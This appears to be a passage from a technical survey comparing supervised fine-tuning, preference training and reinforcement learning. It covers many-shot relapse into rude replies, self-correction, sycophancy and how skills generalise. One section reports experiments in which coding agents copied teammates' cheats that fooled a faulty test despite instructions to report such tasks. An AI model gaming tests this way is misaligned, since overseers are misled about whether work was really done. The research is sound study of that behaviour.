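A second, more worrying difference is length. Ackerman and Panickssery report that the model can take in only 8,192 tokens of text at once (its context window), so they could test at most 48 earlier replies. Anthropic tested up to 256. On one of the four test sets, the slope after training was still negative, at −0.011. Ackerman and Panickssery extrapolate that unwanted replies would return on that set after about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, so training would again only have delayed them. For insults,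 the fitted line is flat and predicts no return, but a line fitted to 48 examples is weak evidence about several hundred. Training on longer conversations might extend the protection.

The model also had only 8 billion parameters, and the method may work less well on a much larger one. Anthropic found that larger models often need fewer examples before they follow the pattern in earlier turns, presumably because they are better at in-context learning. The experiment refutes the view that demonstrations can only raise $C$, but it does not show how far the flat stretch extends.

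### Prior and evidence

Why would ordinary training produce only a delay? Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, treat the model as if it were inferring what kind of text it is continuing. Suppose there are only two kinds of assistant, a polite one and a rude one. The model starts with some prior odds that this assistant is the rude one, and each rude reply multiplies those odds by a factor $q$, which is larger the more probable such a reply is from a rude assistant than from a polite one:

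$$\text{odds after }n\text{ rude replies}=\text{prior odds}\times q^{\,n}$$

If $q=2$ and the prior odds are one in a thousand, the odds are about even after 10 rude replies. Training that cuts the prior odds to one in a million looks like a great success, since the model is now a thousand times less likely to start out rude. Yet 20 rude replies bring the odds back to even. (Here a change in the prior adds a fixed number of examples, whereas raising $C$ in the power law multiplies the number. Both only postpone the change.)

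Arora and colleagues trained small transformers on symbols from five random processes, then fine-tuned them to favour one, to see what fine-tuning changes. Light fine-tuning strongly changed the models' prior but not their knowledge of the other four processes, so examples in the prompt could bring the suppressed behaviour back. Larger models needed more fine-tuning to suppress it properly. DPO changed the models' knowledge of each process more than SFT did, but it also lowered the probability of the favoured process's own symbols, another case of likelihood displacement.

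They then compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The Instruct version had a lower prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples both versions became nearly certain to continue it. Ackerman and Panickssery started from the same Instruct model. Its post-training, which included reinforcement learning, had left it susceptible to the pattern, and training on 4,000 further examples closed most of the gap over the lengths tested. In the Bayesian picture, the recovery demonstrations would have lowered $q$ by teaching the model that a run of rude replies is weak evidence about the next one. No one has checked this by fitting the Bayesian formula to Ackerman and Panickssery's model.

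The Bayesian account is only one interpretation of the data. On seven real models, the Bayesian formula fitted about as well as the power law and two other curves, and Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian. In the toy models, however, when they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the points, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest best.

### When the earlier turn is the model's own mistake

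A model also has to break with an earlier turn when it corrects its own wrong answer. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve math problems, then told it there might be an error and asked it to try again, without revealing whether the first answer was right. Before it was trained to self-correct, the model did worse on its second attempt, mostly because it changed correct answers to wrong ones.

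They tried two kinds of SFT on the model's own material. One used its successful corrections, and the other paired its wrong answers with separately sampled right ones. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right. SCoRe, their own method, uses reinforcement learning with an automatic check of the answer:

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
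|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| SFT on successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| SFT on wrong-right pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

In the second row, where every demonstration began with a mistake, the model learned to change its answer whether or not it was wrong. When right-to-right examples were added, it stopped correcting anything. Kumar and colleagues call this behaviour collapse.

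SCoRe did best, but fixing mistakes accounts for less of its advantage on mathematics than the headline result suggests. It corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers, compared with about 11% for SFT on pairs. The programming results are clearer evidence. When the task was to repair a fixed set of faulty programs by another model, SFT on pairs and SCoRe were almost equal, at 59.8% and 60.6%. When each model had to improve its own programs, SCoRe's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6%, while the SFT model's fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. The SFT model had learned to correct from examples of mistakes that were not its own, which is the mismatch that DAgger addresses.

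Training on the model's own attempts wasn't enough, though. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both attempts also collapsed, because a model can earn full reward by getting the first answer right and repeating it. SCoRe works against this in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and holds the first close to the original model with a KL penalty. The second rewards both attempts, and adds a bonus to the second:

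$$b\,(r_2-r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $b$ is a positive constant. Turning a wrong answer into a right one earns $b$ extra, and spoiling a right one costs $b$. Without the bonus, the gain between attempts fell from 4.4 points to 2.6. So this comparison favours a carefully designed reward over SFT, and says nothing directly about preference pairs.

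Later work found better results from demonstrations. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. Fourteen models not specially trained to reason were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of this gap, so the models often knew enough to correct themselves but didn't start. Tsui found almost no words like this in ordinary SFT datasets, where the typical demonstration contains no errors. SFT on 5,306 worked answers containing corrections reduced the gap in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 76%.

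This doesn't overturn the earlier result, since planted errors resemble the fixed set of faulty programs, on which SFT also did well. Models caught only 4.3–10.8% of the mistakes they had actually made and left uncorrected when Tsui presented those mistakes as someone else's. Tsui's demonstrations also came from reasoning models, whose frequent corrections Tsui attributes to reinforcement learning. SFT may be a good way to pass on a habit of self-correction that a reward first created.

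Several experiments suggest that the habit is easier to teach than the skill:

- *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on replies that start off topic and then recover, with loss only on the recovery. The model tried to correct itself more often but succeeded no more often. The researchers were pushing its activations off topic throughout the test, which may have capped its success.
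- Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, ran SFT on corrections that they had checked. The loss on unseen corrections fell steadily, but the models recovered from errors less often than models trained without the corrections. With only 20 to 25 test questions, and the untrained models already scoring 86–92%, this is a pilot result.
- *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning failed to produce self-correction in Korean in models that reasoned poorly in that language.

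Qiu and Agarwal's result is a warning against measuring recovery by loss alone. A falling loss on recovery demonstrations shows that the model can predict a recovery, but testing whether it will make one requires letting it generate freely.

Preference training can use the same prefixes. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) places a wrong step in the prefix and uses a DPO loss to train the model to prefer a correction over the next wrong step. Comparing that loss with SFT on the same corrections would provide direct evidence on the dispute over demonstrations.

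### Ignoring what the user would like to hear

For sycophancy, a comparison of this kind exists. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, took multiple-choice questions and added a remark in which the user favours a wrong answer. The model first answers the plain question $x$, and this answer $y$ becomes the demonstration for the question with the remark, $x'$:

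$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x')$$

This is SFT on the model's own answers, and it teaches the model to respond as though the remark weren't there. A second version trains the internal activations on $x'$ to match those on $x$, and worked about equally well against sycophancy. For comparison, the researchers ran DPO with the same answer $y$ as the chosen one and the model's actual answer to $x'$ as the rejected one. They also ran SFT on older answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion:

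| Model | Before | SFT on older answers | DPO | SFT on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.8% | 72.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 70.3% | 71.9% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 64.0% | 66.1% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 73.0% | 72.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 81.4% | 73.0% | 89.2% |

SFT on the model's own answers beat DPO on four of the five models, with the learning rate tuned for each method. For agents that repeat their actions, DPO beat SFT by a wide margin. One possible reason for the difference is that Gemini already resisted the suggestion 86% of the time, so the chosen and rejected answers in many pairs may have been nearly the same. Razin and colleagues' refusal pairs were also nearly the same, and training on them also made the trained behaviour rarer. Training on the older answers caused a different problem, cutting Gemini's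 accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.3% to 66.4%.

Consistency training can only spread behaviour the model already shows on the plain question. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied it to models with deliberately instilled faults. The activation version reduced cheating on tasks in all 20 tests, but it made sycophancy worse in 18 of 20 tests on models that were already sycophantic.

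Irpan and colleagues' cue is also contained in a single prompt. Their experiment therefore shows that demonstrations can teach a model to disregard a remark, which is easier than disregarding forty of its own replies. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) reports that researchers have since used consistency training against persona drift, a gradual change in the character a model presents.

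### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

When agents work in teams, the earlier turns may belong to other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only code written to fool the test could pass it. The instructions forbade this and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, marked "accepted" if it had passed the tests. The number of accepted cheats in the record had a striking effect on how many agents cheated:

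| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 17% | 9% |
| 1 | 96% | 58% | 86% |
| 3 | 100% | 68% | 94% |

A single example of a teammate's cheat caused most of the effect, whereas rudeness builds up over many examples. The cheat supplies a method that passes, and the label marking it as accepted suggests that the method is allowed. Vaid partly separated these two influences by adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. This cut copying by GPT-5.6 Luna from 96% to 68%, so the label mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat.

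It mattered less whether the record attributed the cheat to a teammate or to the agent itself. All 84 agents copied a teammate's cheat, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem with an empty record, against 32% of those that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Most of the increase in cheating on the second problem therefore depended on the earlier conversation still being in the prefix.

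Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted one, it reported the faulty test instead, so a trained model can break with this pattern completely. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and no training remedy, and we can't tell from the result which part of that model's training was responsible. The ranking of developers may also not be stable. Vaid cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

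## When learned skills carry over to new tasks

Vaid's agents carried a habit of cheating from one programming problem to the next. Developers want useful skills to carry over too, since no training set contains every request a model will receive. New requests can differ from the training examples in several ways:

- New wording: the problem stays the same but its vocabulary changes, as in a puzzle that names its moves 1 to 4 instead of up, down, left and right.
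- New rules: the prompt changes which answers are right, as in a card game where a king counts as 13 instead of 10.
- New subject: the model does the same kind of work on different material, such as summarising news articles after training on Reddit posts.
- New task: the model does a different kind of work, such as programming after training on mathematics.

These differences can overlap, and the new problems may also be harder. A single score for "generalisation" often mixes several of them.

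### The origin of "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The best-known claim in this area comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that handles text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to combine the values of four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 at test, when every hand contained at least one of them. In a navigation task, the model followed written directions through real city streets. The directions used compass terms such as "northeast" in training and relative terms such as "slightly left" at test. In both tasks, the prompt included the current rule.

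All runs started from a model that had already been through some SFT. One copy then continued with SFT on expert answers, and another trained with PPO for the same amount of computation. A program supplied the reward, which in the card game was 5 for a correct expression and between −1 and −3 for various failures. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the study contains no preference training. The results under the changed rules were:

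| Task | At the start | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are shares of correct single steps, not of completed routes.

The gap comes more from damage caused by SFT than from gains made by reinforcement learning. In the text version of navigation, the model could already handle relative directions, and further SFT destroyed that ability. In the card game, reinforcement learning added only 3.5 points, even though the model had up to five attempts per hand and received the program's feedback on each failed one. In a separate comparison, training with a single attempt per hand added about half a point.

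Reinforcement learning did better than SFT when the pictures changed and the rules stayed the same. Reinforcement learning on cards from black suits raised the model's accuracy on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. Reinforcement learning on routes in New York raised the model's success rate on routes around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. The second test has only 18 routes, so the model went from completing 3 routes to 14 with reinforcement learning and to 2 with SFT.

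Chu and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to SFT itself rather than the data. To test this, they trained on examples that included errors and the program's feedback, and performance under the new rule still fell. But more varied attempts don't help if every example uses the same rule. A demonstration in which a king counts as 10 fits both "use the value in the prompt" and "a king is 10", much as boxed answers to mathematics problems fitted two rules about when to use a box.

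The training hands in reinforcement learning also valued every face card at 10, so a model that ignored the stated rule earned just as much reward. The model therefore can't have learned to read the rule from the reward. More likely, reinforcement learning did less damage to an ability the model already had.

The success of reinforcement learning also depended on how much SFT came before it. Without any SFT, the model gave rambling answers and never received enough reward to improve. Reinforcement learning also couldn't restore performance under the new rule after too much SFT.

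### Varied instructions and written-out reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested whether unchanging instructions cause the failure. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with the commands up, down, left and right, Llama-3.1-8B solved 92% of ordinary puzzles but none of those with different names for the commands in the prompt.

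The researchers then built a fake version of the test, in which the prompt specified numbered commands but the scoring program accepted only the original words. Llama solved 90% of these puzzles, so it had kept its skill at Sokoban and was ignoring the instruction. Early in training, the models mostly used the commands specified in the prompt, so SFT had taught them to stop doing so.

The remedy was to give the four moves random names in each training example and state the names in the prompt. Llama then solved 85–91% of puzzles with unfamiliar command names. For the card game, the researchers varied the value of the face cards during training, but never above 10. They also tried demonstrations with written-out reasoning. The table shows Llama's success rates:

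| Training | Face cards worth 10 | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | A number from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on bare answers | 71% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| The same, with varied rules | 82% | 64% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 96% | 91% | 86% | 80% | 18% |
| The same, with varied rules | 97% | 93% | 89% | 82% | 23% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% | 65% | 37% |

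Training on varied rules taught models to handle a simple change of rule but barely helped on the test that Chu and colleagues had used, where the face cards also introduce numbers larger than any in training. Reasoning helped much more on that test. Unchanging instructions therefore explain only part of the original result.

The comparison also favors SFT. The reasoning demonstrations came from a Qwen3-8B model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on the same two tasks. Reinforcement learning was also a weak baseline in Sokoban, where it left Llama solving only 43% of ordinary puzzles. For every method, Lin and colleagues reported the saved copy of the model with the best average across the tests, including those with new rules. This choice particularly helps SFT on bare answers, whose performance under new instructions typically rises briefly and then collapses.

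### Changing the loss instead of the data

Other researchers have tried to repair the SFT loss. In 2025 Yongliang Wu and colleagues proposed a correction that starts by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning. If $y^*$ is the demonstrated answer to $x$, the SFT gradient equals

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

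where $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 if the sampled answer matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise. In this form, SFT gives a reward only for an exact match, and the less likely the model was to write the answer, the larger the reward. The correction, reward-rectified SFT, cancels this extra weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability $p$, treated as a constant.

The push on the demonstrated token's logit then becomes $p(1-p)$ instead of $1-p$. It falls from 0.5 to 0.25 for a token with a probability of 0.5, and from 0.99 to about 0.01 for one with a probability of 0.01, so training has little effect on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. That limits drift, but one of these tokens may be the step the model needs to learn. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, that methods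 of this type can't distinguish a hard step of reasoning from noise.

Data quality may also explain some of the benefit. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, note that Wu and colleagues' training solutions varied in quality. A loss that ignores surprising tokens can help more with such data than with carefully checked solutions.

### From mathematics to science and programming

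Ren and colleagues kept the ordinary SFT loss and studied transfer to new subjects and tasks. They fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions with long reasoning, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers.

After one pass through the data, the model showed the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics, small gains in science and programming, and worse instruction following. After eight passes, it had improved at all four. Performance on unfamiliar tasks often dipped before it recovered, and the dip tended to coincide with very long answers full of unproductive attempts. Researchers who stopped training during the dip would conclude that SFT doesn't generalise.

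Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of training steps and batch size, a model trained on eight passes through 2,500 problems scored 59.9% on graduate-level science questions, while a model trained on one pass through 20,000 problems scored 46.8%.

The content of the demonstrations mattered just as much. These are Qwen3-14B's scores after training on each of four datasets of about 20,000 examples:

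| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions to the same problems | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| An arithmetic game with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

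The last row is the most striking. In this game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, which involves almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic. Yet training on demonstrations of the game improved performance in programming and science, and it raised mathematics scores more than training on mathematical solutions without reasoning did. Ren and colleagues attribute this to general procedures in the reasoning, such as checking a result and going back after a dead end.

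A base model has not yet learned to answer questions reliably, so some of the gains in the table may come from learning to answer at all. That would explain why short mathematical solutions improved instruction following by more than seven points. It can't explain the 15-point advantage of long reasoning in science, because both versions teach the model to answer. The human-written solutions were often short and incomplete, but they also came from a different kind of author, so their poor results can't be attributed to quality alone.

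The benefit also depended on the model. On the full mathematics data, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained broadly, while the 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little or got worse on every test and kept writing very long answers. Small models seem to copy the length of the reasoning without learning its purpose. The arithmetic game barely helped InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but weaker than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. InternLM's mathematics score rose from 53.7% to 54.5%.

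Ren and colleagues also trained the same model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each sampled answer against the average of its group. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but results elsewhere were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, because the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward. Reasoning improved, but the trained models also complied with harmful requests more often.

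### Matching the number of attempts

Comparisons of reinforcement learning and SFT usually give reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem and SFT a single solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in stages. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO, which raised its average on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning from 33.8 to 43.8. They then used SFT to train the original model on solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B and from the GRPO-trained model.

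SFT on one correct solution per problem matched GRPO in mathematics but did worse on the other tests. Solutions from the GRPO-trained model worked better as training data than those from Qwen3-14B, and a mix with 70% from the GRPO-trained model worked best.

The researchers next increased the number of solutions. SFT on about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as GRPO had produced during training, came close to GRPO on the other tests. When they added about 98,000 incorrect solutions to match GRPO's total number of attempts, SFT did as well as GRPO. SFT on a mix of this larger size, with 90% of the solutions from the GRPO-trained model, did better than GRPO.

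Hou and colleagues suggest that incorrect solutions helped because many contain correct steps before the mistake. They also found that larger datasets cover more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They used another model to label the methods in each solution and counted 138, many of them uncommon. Models trained on more solutions used the uncommon methods more often on the other tests, and got more questions right with them.

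Their mathematical analysis of a very small network gives a reason. Suppose a problem has $K$ valid methods. Rewarding any correct answer trains the network to use them all about equally, while SFT trains it to copy their frequencies in the data. The proof guarantees that the SFT-trained network can solve a new problem requiring a particular method if that method makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the demonstrations. If it makes up at most $1/K$, the SFT-trained network answers correctly with probability at most one half.

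With $K=100$, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%. Shares can't add up to more than 100%, so at most four of the hundred methods can reach the upper threshold at once. The proof is therefore a better explanation of why SFT misses rare methods than of how SFT could match reinforcement learning on all of them.

Some of the gap on the other tests may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with mostly ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2% and the model trained on a single Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%. Random guessing would beat 1.1%, so that model was probably answering in a form the marking program couldn't read. The GRPO-trained model scored 45.7%. On a planning test, however, SFT on single solutions from the GRPO-trained model led to a higher score (58.0%) than GRPO itself (50.1%).

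The replies refute the claim that SFT can only memorise. But when demonstrations contain only answers, without reasoning, and all follow the same rule, SFT tends to make a model apply that rule out of habit instead of following the prompt. Reinforcement learning on the same problems does this much less. Good data can close the gap between the two methods, but in all three replies the best data came entirely or mostly from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. SFT can therefore pass on a skill that generalises, even if it is an inefficient way to discover one.

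### Preference training on a new subject

None of these experiments used preference training. The early evidence on it comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), which compared SFT with RLHF. RLHF generalised better than SFT to out-of-distribution requests but produced less varied outputs.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compared SFT with five preference-training methods. PPO and GRPO used a reward model trained on preference pairs, while DPO and ORPO used the pairs directly. The fifth, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), needs only a label marking each answer as desirable or undesirable.

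In the summarisation experiment, the models trained on Reddit posts and then summarised news articles as well. GPT-5-nano judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. Llama-3.1-8B won this often:

| Training, all on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
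| SFT, then DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude from the gaps in the last column that methods using fixed preference data, such as DPO, are brittle. The news column supports a more favorable reading, since DPO added 22 points to SFT's win rate on news and finished within two points of GRPO and PPO. DPO's gap is large because it improved even more on Reddit posts. PPO's negative gap is not a good result, since PPO made the model worse on the posts it trained on.

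The results were similar for the second model, OLMo-3-7B. After SFT on both kinds of text, it won 40.4% of comparisons on news. DPO on Reddit preferences then raised this to 66.9%, but also produced a gap of 21 points. All three preference methods in the table therefore taught a useful skill that carried over to news, although the judge's biases may account for part of the improvement.

Adding the new subject to the training data helped SFT about as much. Adding news summaries to the Reddit ones in SFT raised Llama's win rate on news from 36.1% to 57.3%. SFT on a larger teacher model's summaries of news articles raised it to 83.4%, and a tenth of those summaries worked just as well. DPO on the teacher's summaries reached only 78.5%. The teacher's better writing explains part of SFT's gain, but most of it came from the subject, since SFT on the teacher's summaries of Reddit posts reached only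 44.2% on news.

In the helpfulness experiment, researchers trained models on answers from a forum for engineers and then tested them on cooking questions. The models scored about the same on cooking as on engineering, whatever the training method. But the model trained with DPO on engineering answers failed in a subtler way. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, it wrote mostly about fat, smoke and the risk of fire. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum, the models trained only on engineering answers lost three to four points.

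The safety experiment tested whether training only on cybercrime requests carried over to requests about violence. With most methods, Llama responded safely to fewer than half of the violence requests. However, with GRPO it responded safely to only 43.9% of the cybercrime requests too, so it had hardly learned the behaviour that was supposed to carry over. KTO without prior SFT was a more informative test, raising OLMo's share of safe responses from 35.9% to 74.5% on cybercrime and from 48.2% to 76.5% on violence.

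### The loss of variety

Preference training can make outputs less varied because its objective turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. If a model is equally likely to write either of two good summaries and the reward model scores one 0.2 higher, the best policy with $\beta=0.1$ writes the higher-scoring summary 88% of the time.

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety by sampling 16 summaries of each text and scoring how much they differed in meaning, where 0 means no difference. Llama's summaries scored 0.46 after SFT on Reddit data, 0.32 after ORPO and 0.24 after DPO.

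Training on the teacher's summaries reduced variety much more. Scores for the methods that use fixed data fell to 0.07–0.08, while PPO and GRPO stayed at 0.22 and 0.25. About 10% of the resulting summaries followed one template that began "The article discusses", compared with 10.5% of the teacher's own summaries and about 0.2% of those written by people. The judge didn't penalise the template, because each summary was good on its own. So preference training isn't the only cause of lost variety, and training on one teacher's answers may reduce it more than applying DPO to human preferences.

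*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* likewise reports that SFT and reward-based training affect variety in different ways. One of them affects the number of likely next tokens differently from the variety of finished answers. Attempts to restore variety usually involve a tradeoff. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that replacing the usual KL penalty with other measures of distance makes outputs more varied but a worse fit for people's preferences.

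### Misleading cues in the training data

A skill can also fail to carry over because the model learned a shortcut. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted shortcuts in training data on purpose. In one dataset, for instance, right answers mentioned a date and wrong ones didn't, although the date was irrelevant. They trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained the cue, then tested them on ordinary questions. The table shows average accuracy as the share of examples with the cue rises from 10% to 90%:

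| Task and cue | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: the answer is always from 1 to 5 | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| Mathematics: right answers contain a certain word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| Questions about a passage: right answers contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| Questions about a passage: the right answer is always "no answer" | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

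Shuieh and colleagues conclude that preference methods hold up better in mathematics and SFT in tasks that depend on a long context. This fits the levels of accuracy fairly well, but not how accuracy changed with more misleading examples. SFT's accuracy did not fall in mathematics, and on questions about a passage it fell more than any other result in the table.

Unequal amounts of training probably explain much of this. SFT made three passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.00002, while DPO made one pass at 0.000003 and KTO one at 0.000005. The models had already been through post-training and were presumably good at school mathematics. SFT may have replaced some of that skill with the dataset's style, and DPO's scores may have stayed steady because it changed the models little. Scores from before the experiment would settle the matter, but the published results don't include them.

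The fall to 10.8% is easier to interpret. SFT teaches the model to reply that a question has no answer when nine in ten demonstrations contain that reply. The model trained with DPO on the same chosen answers mostly kept answering, but that may be because it learned less from them at these settings.

### Where the findings agree and conflict

The studies agree most clearly that varied training data helps skills carry over. Random names for the moves in Sokoban, uncommon methods in mathematics and news articles in summarisation all helped because they varied in training what would later change at test. The studies also agree that the starting model matters. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already gets some reward, and SFT on long reasoning needs a model strong enough to learn the procedure and not just the length.

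The two studies conflict on whether more SFT helps. Chu and colleagues found that further training worsened performance under new rules, while Ren and colleagues found that it eventually improved performance on new subjects. The first study's demonstrations were bare answers under one rule, and the second's were long reasoning on thousands of different problems. The first study's new rules also contradicted the training data, for example by changing the value of a king in a card game, while the second study's new subjects did not.

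Imperfect demonstrations hurt in the study by Ren and colleagues, where the human solutions often skipped steps, but helped in the study by Hou and colleagues, where the added failed attempts included written-out reasoning. Complete reasoning may therefore matter more than a correct final answer, at least when there are also many correct solutions.

Researchers agree less about how well preference training generalises, partly because they measure different things. In summarisation, DPO scored higher than SFT on the new subject when both were trained on the same source data. With Llama, however, DPO's score dropped more than SFT's between the old subject and the new one. The score on the new subject is the more useful measure for a developer who needs good answers there.

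## When good conduct carries over to unfamiliar situations

A good summary looks much the same whether the text comes from Reddit or a newspaper. Good conduct is harder to carry over, because any set of examples fits several rules, and those rules can require different behavior in situations the examples don't cover. Researchers call this underspecification. In a small example from de la Fuente and Conmy, the model mostly kept boxed answers to mathematics. The same experiment also tested a remedy.

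Boxing stood in for habits that developers want everywhere, such as a customer-service assistant always naming its company. The training data were only 150 simple word problems with solutions by GPT-4.1. The researchers added one fixed sentence to the start of every training answer, left the rest of the answer alone, and trained the model again:

| Sentence added to each training answer | Non-mathematical answers boxed |
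|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
| The assistant always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| The same, with no training loss on the boxed answer | 97.4% |
| This question is one of a larger set of problems | 62.5% |
| The assistant always puts full effort into every question | 44.5% |
| Other irrelevant sentences | 21.5–24.7% |

The stated reason seems to work through the prefix. Once the model has written that it always boxes its answers, it tends to continue in line with that statement, even if training never rewarded the box itself. The reason worked about as well anywhere in the first five sentences.

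The irrelevant sentences produced between an eighth and three fifths as much improvement as the stated reason, and de la Fuente and Conmy say they can't explain why. They suggest that mentioning a set of problems may lead the model to treat a request as an exam question with a formatted answer. Another possibility is that the model learns to open every answer with the fixed sentence, which then cues the box that always followed it in training.

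### Why more of the same examples may not help

Let $A$ be the rule "box every answer", $B$ the rule "box answers in mathematics" and $D$ the training data. If training worked like an inference about which rule produced the data, the odds between the rules would be

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}$$

Both rules predict a box on every mathematics problem, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same, whether the dataset contains 150 problems or 150,000. A developer can change the odds by adding data on which the rules differ, such as a boxed answer to a question about gifts, or a sentence that states rule $A$. Earlier training can also change the starting odds. Networks don't carry out this calculation exactly, but it is a useful guide to the experiments that follow.

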